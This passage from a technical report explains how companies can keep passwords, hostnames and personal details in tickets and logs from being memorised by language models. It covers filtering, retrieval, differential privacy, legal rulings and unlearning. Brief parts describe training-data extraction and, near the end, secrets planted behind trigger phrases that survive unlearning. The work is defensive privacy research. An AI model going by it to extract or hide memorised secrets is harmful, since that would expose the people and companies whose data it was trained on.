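Software can keep sensitive values from leaking through its logs by not recording them. For example, the invoicing service can log that it has a password without logging the password itself. Intruders then can't steal the password from the log, AI providers don't receive it there, and models trained on the log can't memorise it. Omitting the password doesn't make the log less useful for training. Leaving out hostnames works less well, because engineers need them for repairs. When an agent's command needs a key, software can insert the key after the model writes the command, which keeps the key out of the transcript unless a program prints it. People can still paste passwords into tickets, as the engineer did in ticket 20417.

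Deleting records sooner limits how many copies of a secret accumulate. Suppose engineers paste the same password into one ticket a month. After two years the company has 24 copies, but if it deletes tickets after three months, it never has more than about three. In the repetition experiment described earlier, Gemma-2-2B revealed few of the values with two copies but nearly all of those with 20. For this to work, the company has to train each new version from the original model instead of continuing with the current one. Early deletion also leaves less for an intruder to copy. However, the model never learns about faults that recur rarely, such as one that appears only when the company closes its books for the year.

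For logs, a company can train on templates. A template is the fixed wording of a log line with a marker in place of each part that changes, so the 720 lines from the invoicing outage could become one:

```
WARN pool timed out host=<*> user=<*>    (720 times in one hour)
```

This removes hostnames, usernames and addresses without anyone having to recognise them as sensitive. The model can still learn that this warning often comes before a failed invoice run, but not which machine failed. It also can't learn that the trouble starts when a queue passes a certain length, because the numbers are removed too.

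Software that finds templates by comparing lines treats whatever stays the same as fixed wording. In those 720 lines only the time changes, so the software would keep `db-inv-03` and `svc_invoice` in the template unless its input also included the warning from other machines. It would also keep a password that a program prints unchanged at every start. Templates taken from the logging statements in the source code avoid this problem.

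Tickets have no such statements, but a model can summarise them. In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) shortened past incident reports this way to save space, cutting one from 864 tokens to 89. However, their instructions asked for precise error codes and specifics from the logs, and the summary kept an identifier for the failed job. Summarising is therefore not a reliable way to remove secrets, especially if the instructions don't ask for their removal.

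Sampling means training on a random part of the records. If a company uses a tenth of its tickets, a password that appears in one ticket has a 90% chance of staying out of the training data. A password in thirty tickets has only a 4% chance, although on average only three copies remain. Even that reduction may help less than it appears to, because random sampling leaves the password's share of the dataset roughly unchanged, and the *Hubble* experiments suggest that this share matters. Sampling also discards about nine-tenths of the examples of rare faults. The company could instead keep a few examples of every kind of fault, which would remove most of the repetition but keep any secrets in tickets about rare faults.

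A company can also keep only people's reactions, such as whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, and discard the code or conversation. A yes or no can't contain a password. Such records can show which of two model versions people prefer, or that they often reject suggestions in a particular programming language, but not what a better suggestion would have been. If the company stores the text with the rating, the record is as sensitive as any other transcript. Using that text only to train a reward model could reduce memorisation, as the code-completion experiment showed, but an intruder could still steal the stored text.

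### Retrieval instead of training

With retrieval, software can check a user's permissions each time they ask a question. If someone outside the invoicing team asks why invoices are late, the search can skip ticket 20417 because she isn't allowed to open it. A model trained on the ticket has no equivalent check. Its weights are the same for everyone, so it could reveal the password to her as readily as to the engineer who wrote the ticket.

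The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), joint guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, makes the same distinction. A company can apply its usual roles and access rights to the searchable store, correct or delete single entries, and enforce retention periods, but it can't control which users receive which information from a model's weights. Similarly, according to *AI in a nutshell 1* from Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD), a company that keeps customers strictly separate and configures the system properly need not fear that other users of the same model will see its internal information.

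In two studies, retrieval mostly gave better answers than fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft used 101,308 incidents from a large cloud provider. For each of 1,000 test incidents, software searched 98,308 earlier ones for the 20 most similar and put their titles, summaries and causes into GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 then wrote the likely cause of the new incident. The researchers compared its answers with those of a GPT-3 model that they had fine-tuned on the most recent 20,000 of the earlier incidents.

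GPT-4 scored 24.8% higher on average than the fine-tuned model across six measures of similarity to the engineers' own explanations. The people responsible for 28 of the incidents rated GPT-4's answers 2.47 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 1.72 for the fine-tuned model's. Neither rating is very good, though the researchers consider even a partly correct answer, which scores 3, very helpful.

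GPT-4 was also the newer and stronger model, so retrieval alone doesn't explain its better results. GPT-3.5-turbo, given past incidents in the same way, did worse than the fine-tuned GPT-3 on four of the six measures. Retrieval could also draw on almost five times as many incidents as the fine-tuning set contained. But the past incidents clearly mattered, because without them GPT-4 did worse than the fine-tuned model on five measures. Their relevance mattered too, since similar incidents raised GPT-4's average score by 49.7% and random ones by only 5.9%.

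GPT-4 scored highest with 20 incidents in the prompt, but going from five to ten improved its scores by only about 2%, and going from ten to 20 by another 0.2%. A company could send five incidents instead of 20 and expose about a quarter as much text, for almost the same quality.

The study also gives a company that does fine-tune a reason to choose a riskier method, computing the loss on the whole record. Zhang and colleagues trained two smaller models, OPT and Bloom, to predict both the incident description and the cause, but trained GPT-3 to predict only the cause. The smaller models scored about 5% higher, which the researchers largely credit to the training method. The method is riskier because it also trains the model to predict any password in the description.

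Tran, Jaumard and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Knowledge Base Construction For Root Cause Analysis*, compared fine-tuning and retrieval on the same models, which removes the main problem with the GPT-4 comparison. They used 1,049 resolved support tickets from a telecom company. Five open models had to turn each ticket into rules linking a network fault to its cause and solution. They fine-tuned each model on about 80% of the data with LoRA, gave it similar past tickets through retrieval, or did both. The table shows scores on METEOR, where higher is better. They preferred this measure of wording to two similar ones because it recognises synonyms.

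| Model | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.128 | 0.303 | 0.261 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.150 | 0.252 | 0.483 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.108 | 0.537 | 0.538 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.094 | 0.431 | 0.428 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.054 | 0.122 | 0.170 |

Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 24 of 25 comparisons across five measures. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval helped Llama 3 a great deal but Mistral hardly at all. Mistral with retrieval alone scored higher on METEOR than Llama 3 with both, although Llama 3 with both did best on two other measures. A company may therefore gain as much by choosing a different model as by training on its tickets.

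These results come from just over 200 test tickets and measure similarity to reference answers, not whether the advice worked. Tran and colleagues don't state whether the searchable store excluded the test tickets. If it didn't, the models could have copied the answers from it. Retrieval added about four seconds to each response, which would rarely matter during an outage but could annoy someone using a coding assistant.

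### What retrieval can still leak

Neither study measured leaks. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 repeated the cause of a retrieved incident almost word for word. It could repeat a password from a retrieved incident just as accurately, without having memorised anything.

Permission checks prevent an assistant from leaking secrets in stored tickets only if the permissions are right. If a company lets all its staff open most tickets, a password that was hard to find in an old ticket becomes easy to find once an assistant can search for it. Even a user entitled to read a ticket may not need the password in it. The company therefore still has to filter secrets out of the store.

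The retrieved tickets also go to whoever runs the model, so retrieval doesn't protect against the kind of theft from AI providers that Dragos observed. A company can avoid this by running the model itself. According to the DSK, retrieval makes this easier, because a smaller model may be good enough when it doesn't have to supply the facts. Osborne Clarke's *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), a law firm's summary of the risks, recommends logging as little as possible. Otherwise the tickets end up in stored transcripts, which the company might later use to train a model.

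The DSK also warns that an attacker might work out whether a particular record is in the store, or plant false documents there. It adds that the model might combine details about a person from the store with what it learned about them in training, and users might not notice this from the answer. The guidance gives no figures for how often any of this happens.

### Separate models for separate groups

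A company can train a separate model for each customer, or for each group of staff with the same permissions. LoRA makes this much cheaper because the company can keep one shared model and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on each group's records. When someone asks a question, the software loads the adapter for their group. In the earlier example of LoRA at rank 8, adapters for a thousand customers would together take up only about four times as much space as the one matrix they modify.

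The model then never answers one customer's questions using weights trained on another customer's tickets, provided that the software always loads the right adapter and the shared model was not trained on customers' tickets. If a customer leaves, the company can delete that customer's adapter instead of retraining a model that all customers share. That would make a promise like Atlassian's much easier to keep.

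Training a separate model for each customer doesn't prevent leaks within that customer's organisation. It may make them more likely, because a hostname or a repeated key makes up a larger share of one customer's records than of the pooled records. Each model also can't learn from faults in other customers' systems, and vendors want to pool data mainly to make that learning possible.

A company's permissions are often too complicated for this approach. With ten groups of records there are 1,023 possible combinations of access, and some tickets may be open to only three people. Permissions also change. If a manager restricts a ticket after training, a retrieval system can apply the change at the next question, but the adapter has already been trained on the ticket.

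### Short-lived credentials

Some services can issue a credential that expires after an hour instead of a password that works for years. A program proves its identity, receives a temporary token and requests a new one when the old one expires. If the engineer in ticket 20417 had pasted such a token, it would almost certainly have expired before anyone trained a model on the ticket, so nobody could use it to open the database even if the model had memorised it.

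How short a token's lifetime must be depends on how soon a model trained on the data is released. With Cursor's five-hour training cycle, a one-hour token would expire before the next version came out, but a one-day token might not. Short lifetimes also help when text leaks directly rather than through a model, but they must be very short to stop a thief like the one in the Dragos study, who tried some keys within hours.

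Using temporary tokens takes nothing useful away from the model, but older systems may not support them. A program must also prove its identity to get a token, and if it does so with a long-lived key, that key can leak instead. Expiry also doesn't protect hostnames or personal data.

### When the law applies

The GDPR makes minimisation a legal duty. A company may use personal data only if the data is adequate, relevant and necessary for a particular purpose. The duty would cover the name of the engineer who wrote ticket 20417, but usually not the name of a database server or the password of an account that no individual owns.

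A company that relies on a "legitimate interest" to justify training on personal data has to show that no less intrusive method would serve the purpose. Research on retrieval could make that harder to show, because a company that can diagnose faults just as well by retrieving tickets has a weaker argument that it needed to train on customers' details. The DSK accepts that retrieval, depending on its design, may be one of several measures that reduce the risk to the people concerned.

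The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, lists practical steps for minimisation in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It suggests that companies consider synthetic data first, define precisely what they will collect, exclude certain categories, and filter or pseudonymise the rest. The guidelines are a draft for consultation and concern data from the web, but these steps would all make sense for tickets and logs too.

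It's less clear whether the law applies to the trained model itself. If a model contains personal data, a customer may be able to demand that the company erase her details from it. If it doesn't, she can make demands only about the training records and the model's inputs and outputs.

In December 2024 the EDPB told the Irish regulator, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, that authorities can't assume that every model trained on personal data is anonymous. Training may leave information about a person in the weights, and storing it as numbers doesn't make the model anonymous if someone can get it back out. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their data from the model or that the model would reveal it in answer to a question, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the methods that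 people are reasonably likely to use.

This is a strict standard for a model trained on tickets, because the model could fail if even one person's phone number can be extracted. A model designed to answer questions about particular people from its training data, such as which engineer looks after a system, can't be anonymous. The Board does allow authorities to expect different levels of testing for internal and public models. Fewer people can attack an internal model, but employees are more likely than outsiders to know the wording around the sensitive details.

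Authorities should also check whether the company minimised and filtered the data, used protective training methods, tested the model and documented its work. If they can't confirm that these measures were effective, they may conclude that the company has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. A company that uses someone else's model should make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully.

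### The case against, and the rulings since

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached the opposite conclusion in July 2024. Its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* gave two reasons for the view that a language model doesn't store personal data at all.

One of the authority's arguments concerns tokens. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights represent how likely such fragments are to follow one another. The authority considers these likelihoods facts about language, unlike an IP address or a vehicle identification number, which is meant to identify a particular device or car and, through it, a person.

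The other reason is that extraction takes too much effort. Under European case law, data is personal only if someone could identify the person by legal means and without disproportionate time, cost and labour. An attacker needs expertise, may break German law, and can't confirm a result without the training data. The authority knew about the $200 attack on ChatGPT, but pointed out that the $200 covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the comparison with terabytes of text.

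The argument about tokens is weak. A password also consists of ordinary tokens, and a model that outputs them in the right order has retained the password in every way that matters to its owner. The argument about effort is stronger, at least for strangers attacking a model trained on the whole web. It is less convincing for a model fine-tuned on a company's own tickets, because a colleague may know how such tickets usually begin and can check a phone number by calling it.

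The disagreement also matters less in practice than it seems. HmbBfDI still requires a legal basis for training on personal data, recommends using as little of it as possible in fine-tuning, and wants companies to block extraction attacks. The main differences are that, in its view, people can't demand changes to the model itself, and a developer's unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

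The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) proposed a middle position, that a model contains personal data only if people with access to it are reasonably likely to enter something that makes it output the data. The same model could then contain personal data when one company uses it but not when another does.

A later judgment supports this way of thinking about datasets. In EDPS v SRB, the EU Court of Justice ruled on 4 September 2025 that pseudonymised data can be personal for the organisation that created it and anonymous for a recipient who can't identify anyone (McCann FitzGerald, *Signposts from Luxembourg*). Lewis Silkin expects the ruling to help organisations that train AI on data from others (*It's nothing personal*, 2025). A vendor might benefit if its customers replaced all names before sending their tickets and kept the key. But the free text of a ticket often identifies people in other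 ways, such as describing the only patient who complained on a certain day.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) assess anonymity separately for each recipient, according to Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* (2026).

The clearest rulings on whether weights can contain a particular text come from copyright law. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided a case that GEMA, a music rights organisation, had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court accepted that training data can become embedded in a model's weights and remain retrievable. The lyrics were too long and complex for the model's output to match them by coincidence. In July 2026 GEMA also largely won a case against Suno, which makes a music generator. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second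 transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), the court held that memorised works in a model on German servers are infringing copies.

These rulings count against Hamburg's argument about tokens, since lyrics consist of the same kinds of fragments as names. Critics such as the law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Do LLMs actually store data?*, object that a model's output depends on the prompt as well as the training, so producing a text doesn't prove that the model stores it. Neither judgment is final, and the question in copyright law is whether someone made a copy, not whether information relates to a person. No court seems to have decided yet whether a language model contains personal data under the GDPR.

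The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) reports recent discussions with several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models.

### Security guidance

Data protection law doesn't cover most passwords and hostnames, but security guidance does. The most relevant official document is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

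The agencies recommend minimising and anonymising data when collecting it, and replacing sensitive values with realistic invented ones where possible. They also want companies to protect user feedback that enters a model as carefully as other training data. This would apply to the ratings and transcripts in a feedback loop.

They also advise companies to generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input. For retrieval, an answer based on a restricted ticket would then be restricted too. If a company applied the same rule to training data, only people allowed to read every ticket could use a model trained on all of them, which would defeat the purpose of most company-wide assistants.

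The guidance is less helpful on memorisation. The three risks it examines in depth are problems in the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and data that changes over time until the model no longer fits it. A company could protect its tickets against all three and still train a model that reveals the passwords in them.

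## Can the training method prevent memorisation, or can a model be made to forget?

A company that filters its tickets and collects less data will still train on some passwords it missed. It can limit the damage by training the model so that no single record has much influence on it. Differential privacy is the main way to do this with a mathematical guarantee, and it works even if nobody has recognised the password.

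### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a company could train one model on all its tickets and another on all of them except ticket 20417. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that leaving out the ticket barely changes the chance of any outcome. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition:

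Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training method, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of outcomes, such as all the models that print the password. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one record can make an outcome. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which is 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, 2.7 at 1, 148 at 5 and almost 3,000 at 8. Delta (δ) is a small probability that the guarantee fails.

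Suppose an attacker already knows all but the last four digits of the password in ticket 20417. Without a model trained on the ticket, one guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If the company trains on the ticket with an epsilon of 5, that chance can rise to at most 148 in 10,000, or about 1.5%, plus δ, however cleverly the attacker questions the model.

For a long random key, 148 times the chance of a lucky guess is still practically zero, so δ sets the limit on the chance of leaking the key. A method that published each ticket with probability 0.00001 would satisfy the definition with a δ of 0.00001, yet it would publish about 20 of two million tickets. The company therefore needs a δ well below one divided by the number of records.

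The guarantee does little for strings that are easy to guess. An attacker who knows that the company has eight invoicing databases has a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the number in `db-inv-03`, and 148 times that is more than 100%. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) explains that differential privacy limits how much training on a record increases an attacker's chance of success, but that the harm depends on how high that chance ends up.

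Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, worked out how unpredictable a secret has to be. If δ is zero and the attacker may make m guesses, the chance of success stays below τ (for any τ up to one half) when the secret has at least this many bits of unpredictability:

1.44 × ε + log₂(m ÷ τ)

At an epsilon of 5, a secret needs 13.9 bits of randomness to keep the chance of guessing it in one try below 1%. Four random digits have 13.3 bits, slightly too few, while a random key of 30 letters and digits has about 179. A simulation with an epsilon of 1 stayed within the privacy guarantee even though an attacker with four guesses recovered a predictable secret 41% of the time, compared with 1% for a random 10-bit secret.

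### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD is ordinary training with two changes, clipping and noise. In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and moves the weights accordingly. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, set out the private version, which repeats these steps:

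1. Pick a batch at random, with each record having the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C ÷ ‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length and C is the greatest length allowed.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and divide by the expected batch size, B.
5. Add random noise to every number in the result, with a standard deviation of σC ÷ B.
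6. Update the weights.

Suppose C is 1, B is 64 and σ is 1. Ticket 20417 contains a password that the model predicts badly, so its gradient might have a length of 8. Clipping cuts this to 1, and dividing by B leaves a contribution of length 1/64, or about 0.016. The noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 1/64. Across the 65,536 weights in the earlier LoRA example, the noise is about 256 times as long as the ticket's contribution.

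The model can still learn what many tickets have in common, because thousands of them push the weights in a similar direction step after step, while the noise points in a new direction each time and partly cancels out. The password in ticket 20417 affects the weights too few times to stand out from the noise.

Before training, software adds up the privacy loss over the planned steps and finds the smallest σ that meets the chosen epsilon. Larger batches help because the same noise is divided by a larger B, but they require more computation. Computing and clipping a separate gradient for each record also takes extra memory or time.

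### When a password appears in many tickets

The guarantee usually covers one record, while a password may appear in dozens. If D and D′ differ in k records, the general rule multiplies epsilon by k. Delta grows even faster:

δ for k records = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

This table applies the rule to an epsilon of 5 and a delta of 0.00001, the settings in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*.

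| Tickets containing the password | Epsilon | Largest increase in probability | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 148 times | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 10 | 22,026 times | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 15 | 3.3 million times | 0.22 |
| 4 | 20 | 485 million times | Above 1 |
| 50 | 250 | More than 10¹⁰⁸ times | Above 1 |

A delta of 1 allows the guarantee to fail every time, so by this rule the guarantee is meaningless from four copies on. The rule is pessimistic because it covers any private training method. A calculation specific to DP-SGD can give smaller numbers, but Ganesh and colleagues note that the privacy loss still grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies. For a delta of zero, Che and colleagues found the exact limit on how far k copies can move any memorisation score that ranges from 0 to 1. This limit is somewhat lower than the simple rule suggests, for example 0.63 instead of 0.76 for two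 copies at an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 5, it is above 0.99 for two or more copies and so rules out almost nothing.

Yet Noor and colleagues extracted nothing from models trained with an epsilon of 5, even at 50 repetitions. Both results can be true because the guarantee is an upper limit that covers every possible dataset and attacker, while the experiment tested two kinds of attack on four models. The proof allows for an attacker who knows all the other records and sees the weights after every step, whereas the attackers in the experiment saw only text from the finished model.

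The noise also made the models learn less well in general. A model that does poorly on a task after training on 20,000 examples of it is unlikely to memorise a value that appears in 50 out of more than 83,000 examples.

Che and colleagues found a similar gap between the privacy guarantee and the memorisation they measured. They fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-410M, using differential privacy with epsilons from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each canary. They extracted none of the canaries, and the memorisation score never exceeded 0.006. Without differential privacy, the score rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight. The experiment could have detected a violation of the theoretical limit in only eight of the 28 private settings, because the limit was too high in the others.

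DP-SGD therefore seems to protect repeated passwords well in practice, but a vendor can't honestly promise customers that this protection is mathematically guaranteed. Removing most copies of a password before training would help restore the guarantee, which is much stronger for one copy than for four.

Repeated training in a feedback loop also weakens the guarantee. If a company trains ten versions of its model on the same ticket, each with an epsilon of 5, the guarantee against an attacker who has all ten has a combined epsilon of up to 50, although more careful accounting usually gives a lower figure. If a privately trained model writes a memorised password into a log, that version's guarantee still covers the copy. But if an agent copies the password from its prompt, the log contains the original secret, unprotected by noise, and each such copy counts as another record.

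### Protecting a whole customer or a whole secret

A vendor can define D and D′ as datasets that differ in all of one customer's records. The software then computes one gradient from each customer's records and clips it. A password that appears in 50 of a customer's tickets gets no more influence than one that appears once, and the guarantee covers all 50 tickets.

Customer-level protection usually requires much more noise, relative to what the model learns, than protecting individual tickets. A vendor with two million tickets from 500 customers can average at most 500 gradients at each step, one per customer, however many tickets each customer has. Customer-level protection therefore suits a service with millions of small customers better than one with a few hundred large ones.

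Grouping by person works less well inside a single company. If thirty engineers paste the same database command, a guarantee for each engineer treats the password in it as thirty separate cases.

Ganesh and colleagues group the records by secret instead. Their example is a trading company that wants to give all its staff a coding assistant without revealing one team's algorithms to another. They argue that ordinary differential privacy is stricter than such a company needs, because it also hides whether a secret exists and protects every secret equally. Their guarantee limits only the chance that someone reconstructs a secret's content, and the company can set a different limit for each secret.

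The method weights each record so that as much data as possible stays in use and no secret appears more often than its limit allows. Records with higher weights enter the batches more often, and the software then adds just enough noise to meet every limit.

They tested this on 1.7 million scientific abstracts, using rare words that each appeared in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts as stand-ins for secrets. They assumed that an attacker had a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing a secret, and allowed training to raise this to between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000. Compared with private training on the whole dataset, the weighting reduced the noise about eightfold and the model's error on new text by about 7.5%. The model was tiny, and the privacy calculation assumed a dataset and batches ten times larger than the real ones, so the size of the benefit may differ in practice.

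The main drawback is that the company has to know which records contain which secrets. If it has that list for its passwords, it can mask them instead. The method is more useful for secrets it can't mask without losing what it wants the model to learn, such as an algorithm spread over many files.

### VaultGemma

Companies can also start from a model that someone else has trained with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the one-billion-parameter Google model that appeared in the repetition experiments. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B. The training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch.

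The guarantee is an epsilon of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Repeated sequences count as separate records, and the data could include the same document up to seven times. Under the general rule for repeated records, seven copies give an epsilon of 14 and a δ of about 0.00002, which still protects a long random key. At 13 copies the rule gives no guarantee, and some keys on the web probably appear in more than 13 files.

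Sinha and colleagues tested a privately trained model on about a million passages from its training data, giving it 50 tokens of each and comparing its continuation with the next 50. They found no copies, either exact or with up to a tenth of the text changed. Every Gemma model without private training had memorised a detectable amount. However, a broad sample is likely to contain few heavily repeated passages, so the test provides less evidence about whether the model memorised those.

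The privacy protection made VaultGemma much less accurate. This table compares its percentage scores with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
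| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates the loss at about five years of progress. For a company fine-tuning on its tickets, starting from a privately trained model mainly protects other people's data. It does not protect the tickets, and VaultGemma still revealed some of the canaries in the repetition experiments.

### How low should epsilon be?

Marek and colleagues recommend an epsilon below 0.1, which is far stricter than the values that prevented extraction in the other experiments. They fine-tuned models with several privacy levels and methods, then tested them with membership inference. The table shows how well their strongest attack distinguished training records from new ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model was Pythia 1B, whose original training data is public.

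| Fine-tuning data | Method | No privacy | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original training data | LoRA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Similar to the original training data | All weights | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Different from it | LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Different from it | All weights | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

On average, the models leaked more about data that resembled their original training data, even when the exact texts had not been in it. Support tickets in plain English, or code in a popular language, may therefore be at greater risk than logs in an unusual format. At the same epsilon, models trained with LoRA generally leaked less than models with all their weights trained. The formal guarantee limits only worst-case leakage, so two methods with the same epsilon can leak quite different amounts.

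The strongest attack required a second model trained in the same way on similar private data. An attacker who compared the fine-tuned model only with the public original scored about 0.55 or lower on average at an epsilon of 8. An outsider would probably struggle to get similar tickets to train the second model, but a former employee might have some.

Much of the disagreement over epsilon comes from measuring different harms. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing at epsilons of 3, 5 or 8, and their membership test, though a weaker one, scored near chance. A company worried about passwords could reasonably use such values, but a clinic that has to hide whose complaints it trained on has more reason to choose 0.1. The benchmark is a poor guide to which method best protects passwords because its extraction results are reported inconsistently. Prefix tuning, which trains added inputs instead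 of the model's weights, is described as the most vulnerable method in one passage and the least vulnerable in another.

A low epsilon also helps protect repeated text. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a δ of 0.00001, 50 copies give an epsilon of 5 and a δ of about 0.014, so the guarantee still limits the chance of extracting a random key to about 1.4%. But a lower epsilon requires more noise, and the company would have to check whether the model still learns enough from the tickets to be worth training.

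### Combining two models

Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, protect the training data without adding noise. They split it into two halves, fine-tune one model on each, and restrict the output to text that both models rate as probable. If a password appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half would give it a low probability.

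For one digit of the password, for example, the model that saw the ticket gives the correct digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. The other model gives every digit 0.1. An older method takes the smaller probability for each digit, which is 0.1 for the correct one and 0.01 for each of the rest, and then scales them to add up to 1. The correct digit ends up at 53%, which is still far too high, because memorisation lowered the probabilities of the other nine digits and taking the smaller value keeps them low.

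Segal and colleagues first divide each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, so that one very high value no longer distorts the comparison. Taking the smaller value then gives the correct digit a probability of only 15%. They also keep each model's values only for the ten tokens where fine-tuning mattered most, and use the original model's values for the rest.

The method was tested on LLaMA2-7B, with 3,000 examples in each half and 50 passes over the data to encourage memorisation. One dataset paired invented names with ten-digit ID numbers. In another test, the attacker knew the beginning of a mathematics abstract and tried to get the next token.

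| System | Full ID numbers recovered | Correct next tokens from training abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no protection | 73% | 84% |
| Two models, older method | 15% | 69% |
| Two models, new method | Below 0.1% | 46% |
| One model, on text it had not seen | Practically 0% | 38% |

The new method's results came close to those for text the model had never seen. It predicted new text about as well as a single model trained on only half of the data, and sometimes better. The main comparison therefore does not show what a company would lose by not training one model on all the data.

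The proof limits how much more probable the protected system can make a token than a comparison model trained without the target. Treating this as a limit on extraction requires assuming that comparing those two probabilities is the best attack. The limit also contains a factor that was expected to be small and was checked in experiments, but was not proved to be small.

The proof also assumes that at least one of the two halves contains neither the secret nor an equivalent of it. This is a serious problem for operational data. If a company divides its tickets at random, a password that appears in two tickets has a 50% chance of ending up in both halves, and one that appears in thirty is almost certain to. A vendor can avoid most of this overlap by keeping all of a customer's records in one half. A company that trains on its own records has no simple way to divide them, although Segal and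 colleagues suggest grouping similar examples. They also cite earlier work in which a related method gave comparable protection when up to a third of the data overlapped, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

The company has to run three models to generate each token, though it can run them at the same time. Anyone who obtains the two fine-tuned models can query them separately, which defeats the protection. By contrast, DP-SGD's guarantee also applies to a stolen copy of the weights.

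### Full retraining

If a model has already memorised a password, private fine-tuning won't reliably remove it. Marek and colleagues counted the passages that Pythia 1B had memorised in its original training and could still reproduce after private fine-tuning. The count often stayed above 460 with most methods and fell only to about 430 with prefix tuning at an epsilon of 0.1.

Full retraining is the most dependable remedy. The company removes every copy of the password from the data and trains again from a checkpoint whose training data never included it. Even then, the earlier deletion experiments showed that the new model may reveal other people's details, and that someone who kept the old checkpoint can use it to find what the company deleted.

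How much the company has to retrain depends on which training stage used the password. Retraining a LoRA adapter on a few thousand tickets is a small job. But if the password was in the data for a model trained from scratch, the company has to repeat the entire run, which is rarely realistic for one ticket.

Retraining takes less computation if the company divides the data in advance. In sharding, it trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their answers. To delete a record, it retrains only the models whose parts contained that record. With 20 parts, deleting one ticket takes about a twentieth of the work, but each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data. The two-model system would similarly need to retrain only one half.

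### Approximate unlearning

Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. Che and colleagues tested two. Gradient difference raises the loss on the text to forget and lowers it on the text to keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the text to forget less likely, but its updates shrink as that text's probability falls, which limits the damage to the model's other abilities.

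The researchers first fine-tuned two models on data containing planted secrets. Some secrets followed ordinary text, as a password follows a database command. Others appeared only after an unusual trigger phrase. The researchers then ran each unlearning method until the model passed a standard check for having forgotten both kinds. In the last column, a higher perplexity means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

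| Model and method | Ordinary secrets still recovered | Secrets recovered with the trigger | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, NPO | 2% | 81% | 22.5 → 28.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gradient difference | 4% | 100% | 22.5 → 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, NPO | 12% | 100% | 21.3 → 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, gradient difference | 8% | 100% | 21.3 → 60.2 |

Before negative preference optimisation (NPO), attackers could recover 92% of the ordinary secrets from Pythia and 83% from Qwen, so unlearning did work for the wording it targeted. It failed for the trigger because the text the model was meant to retain still included the trigger documents, and training on that text preserved the secrets.

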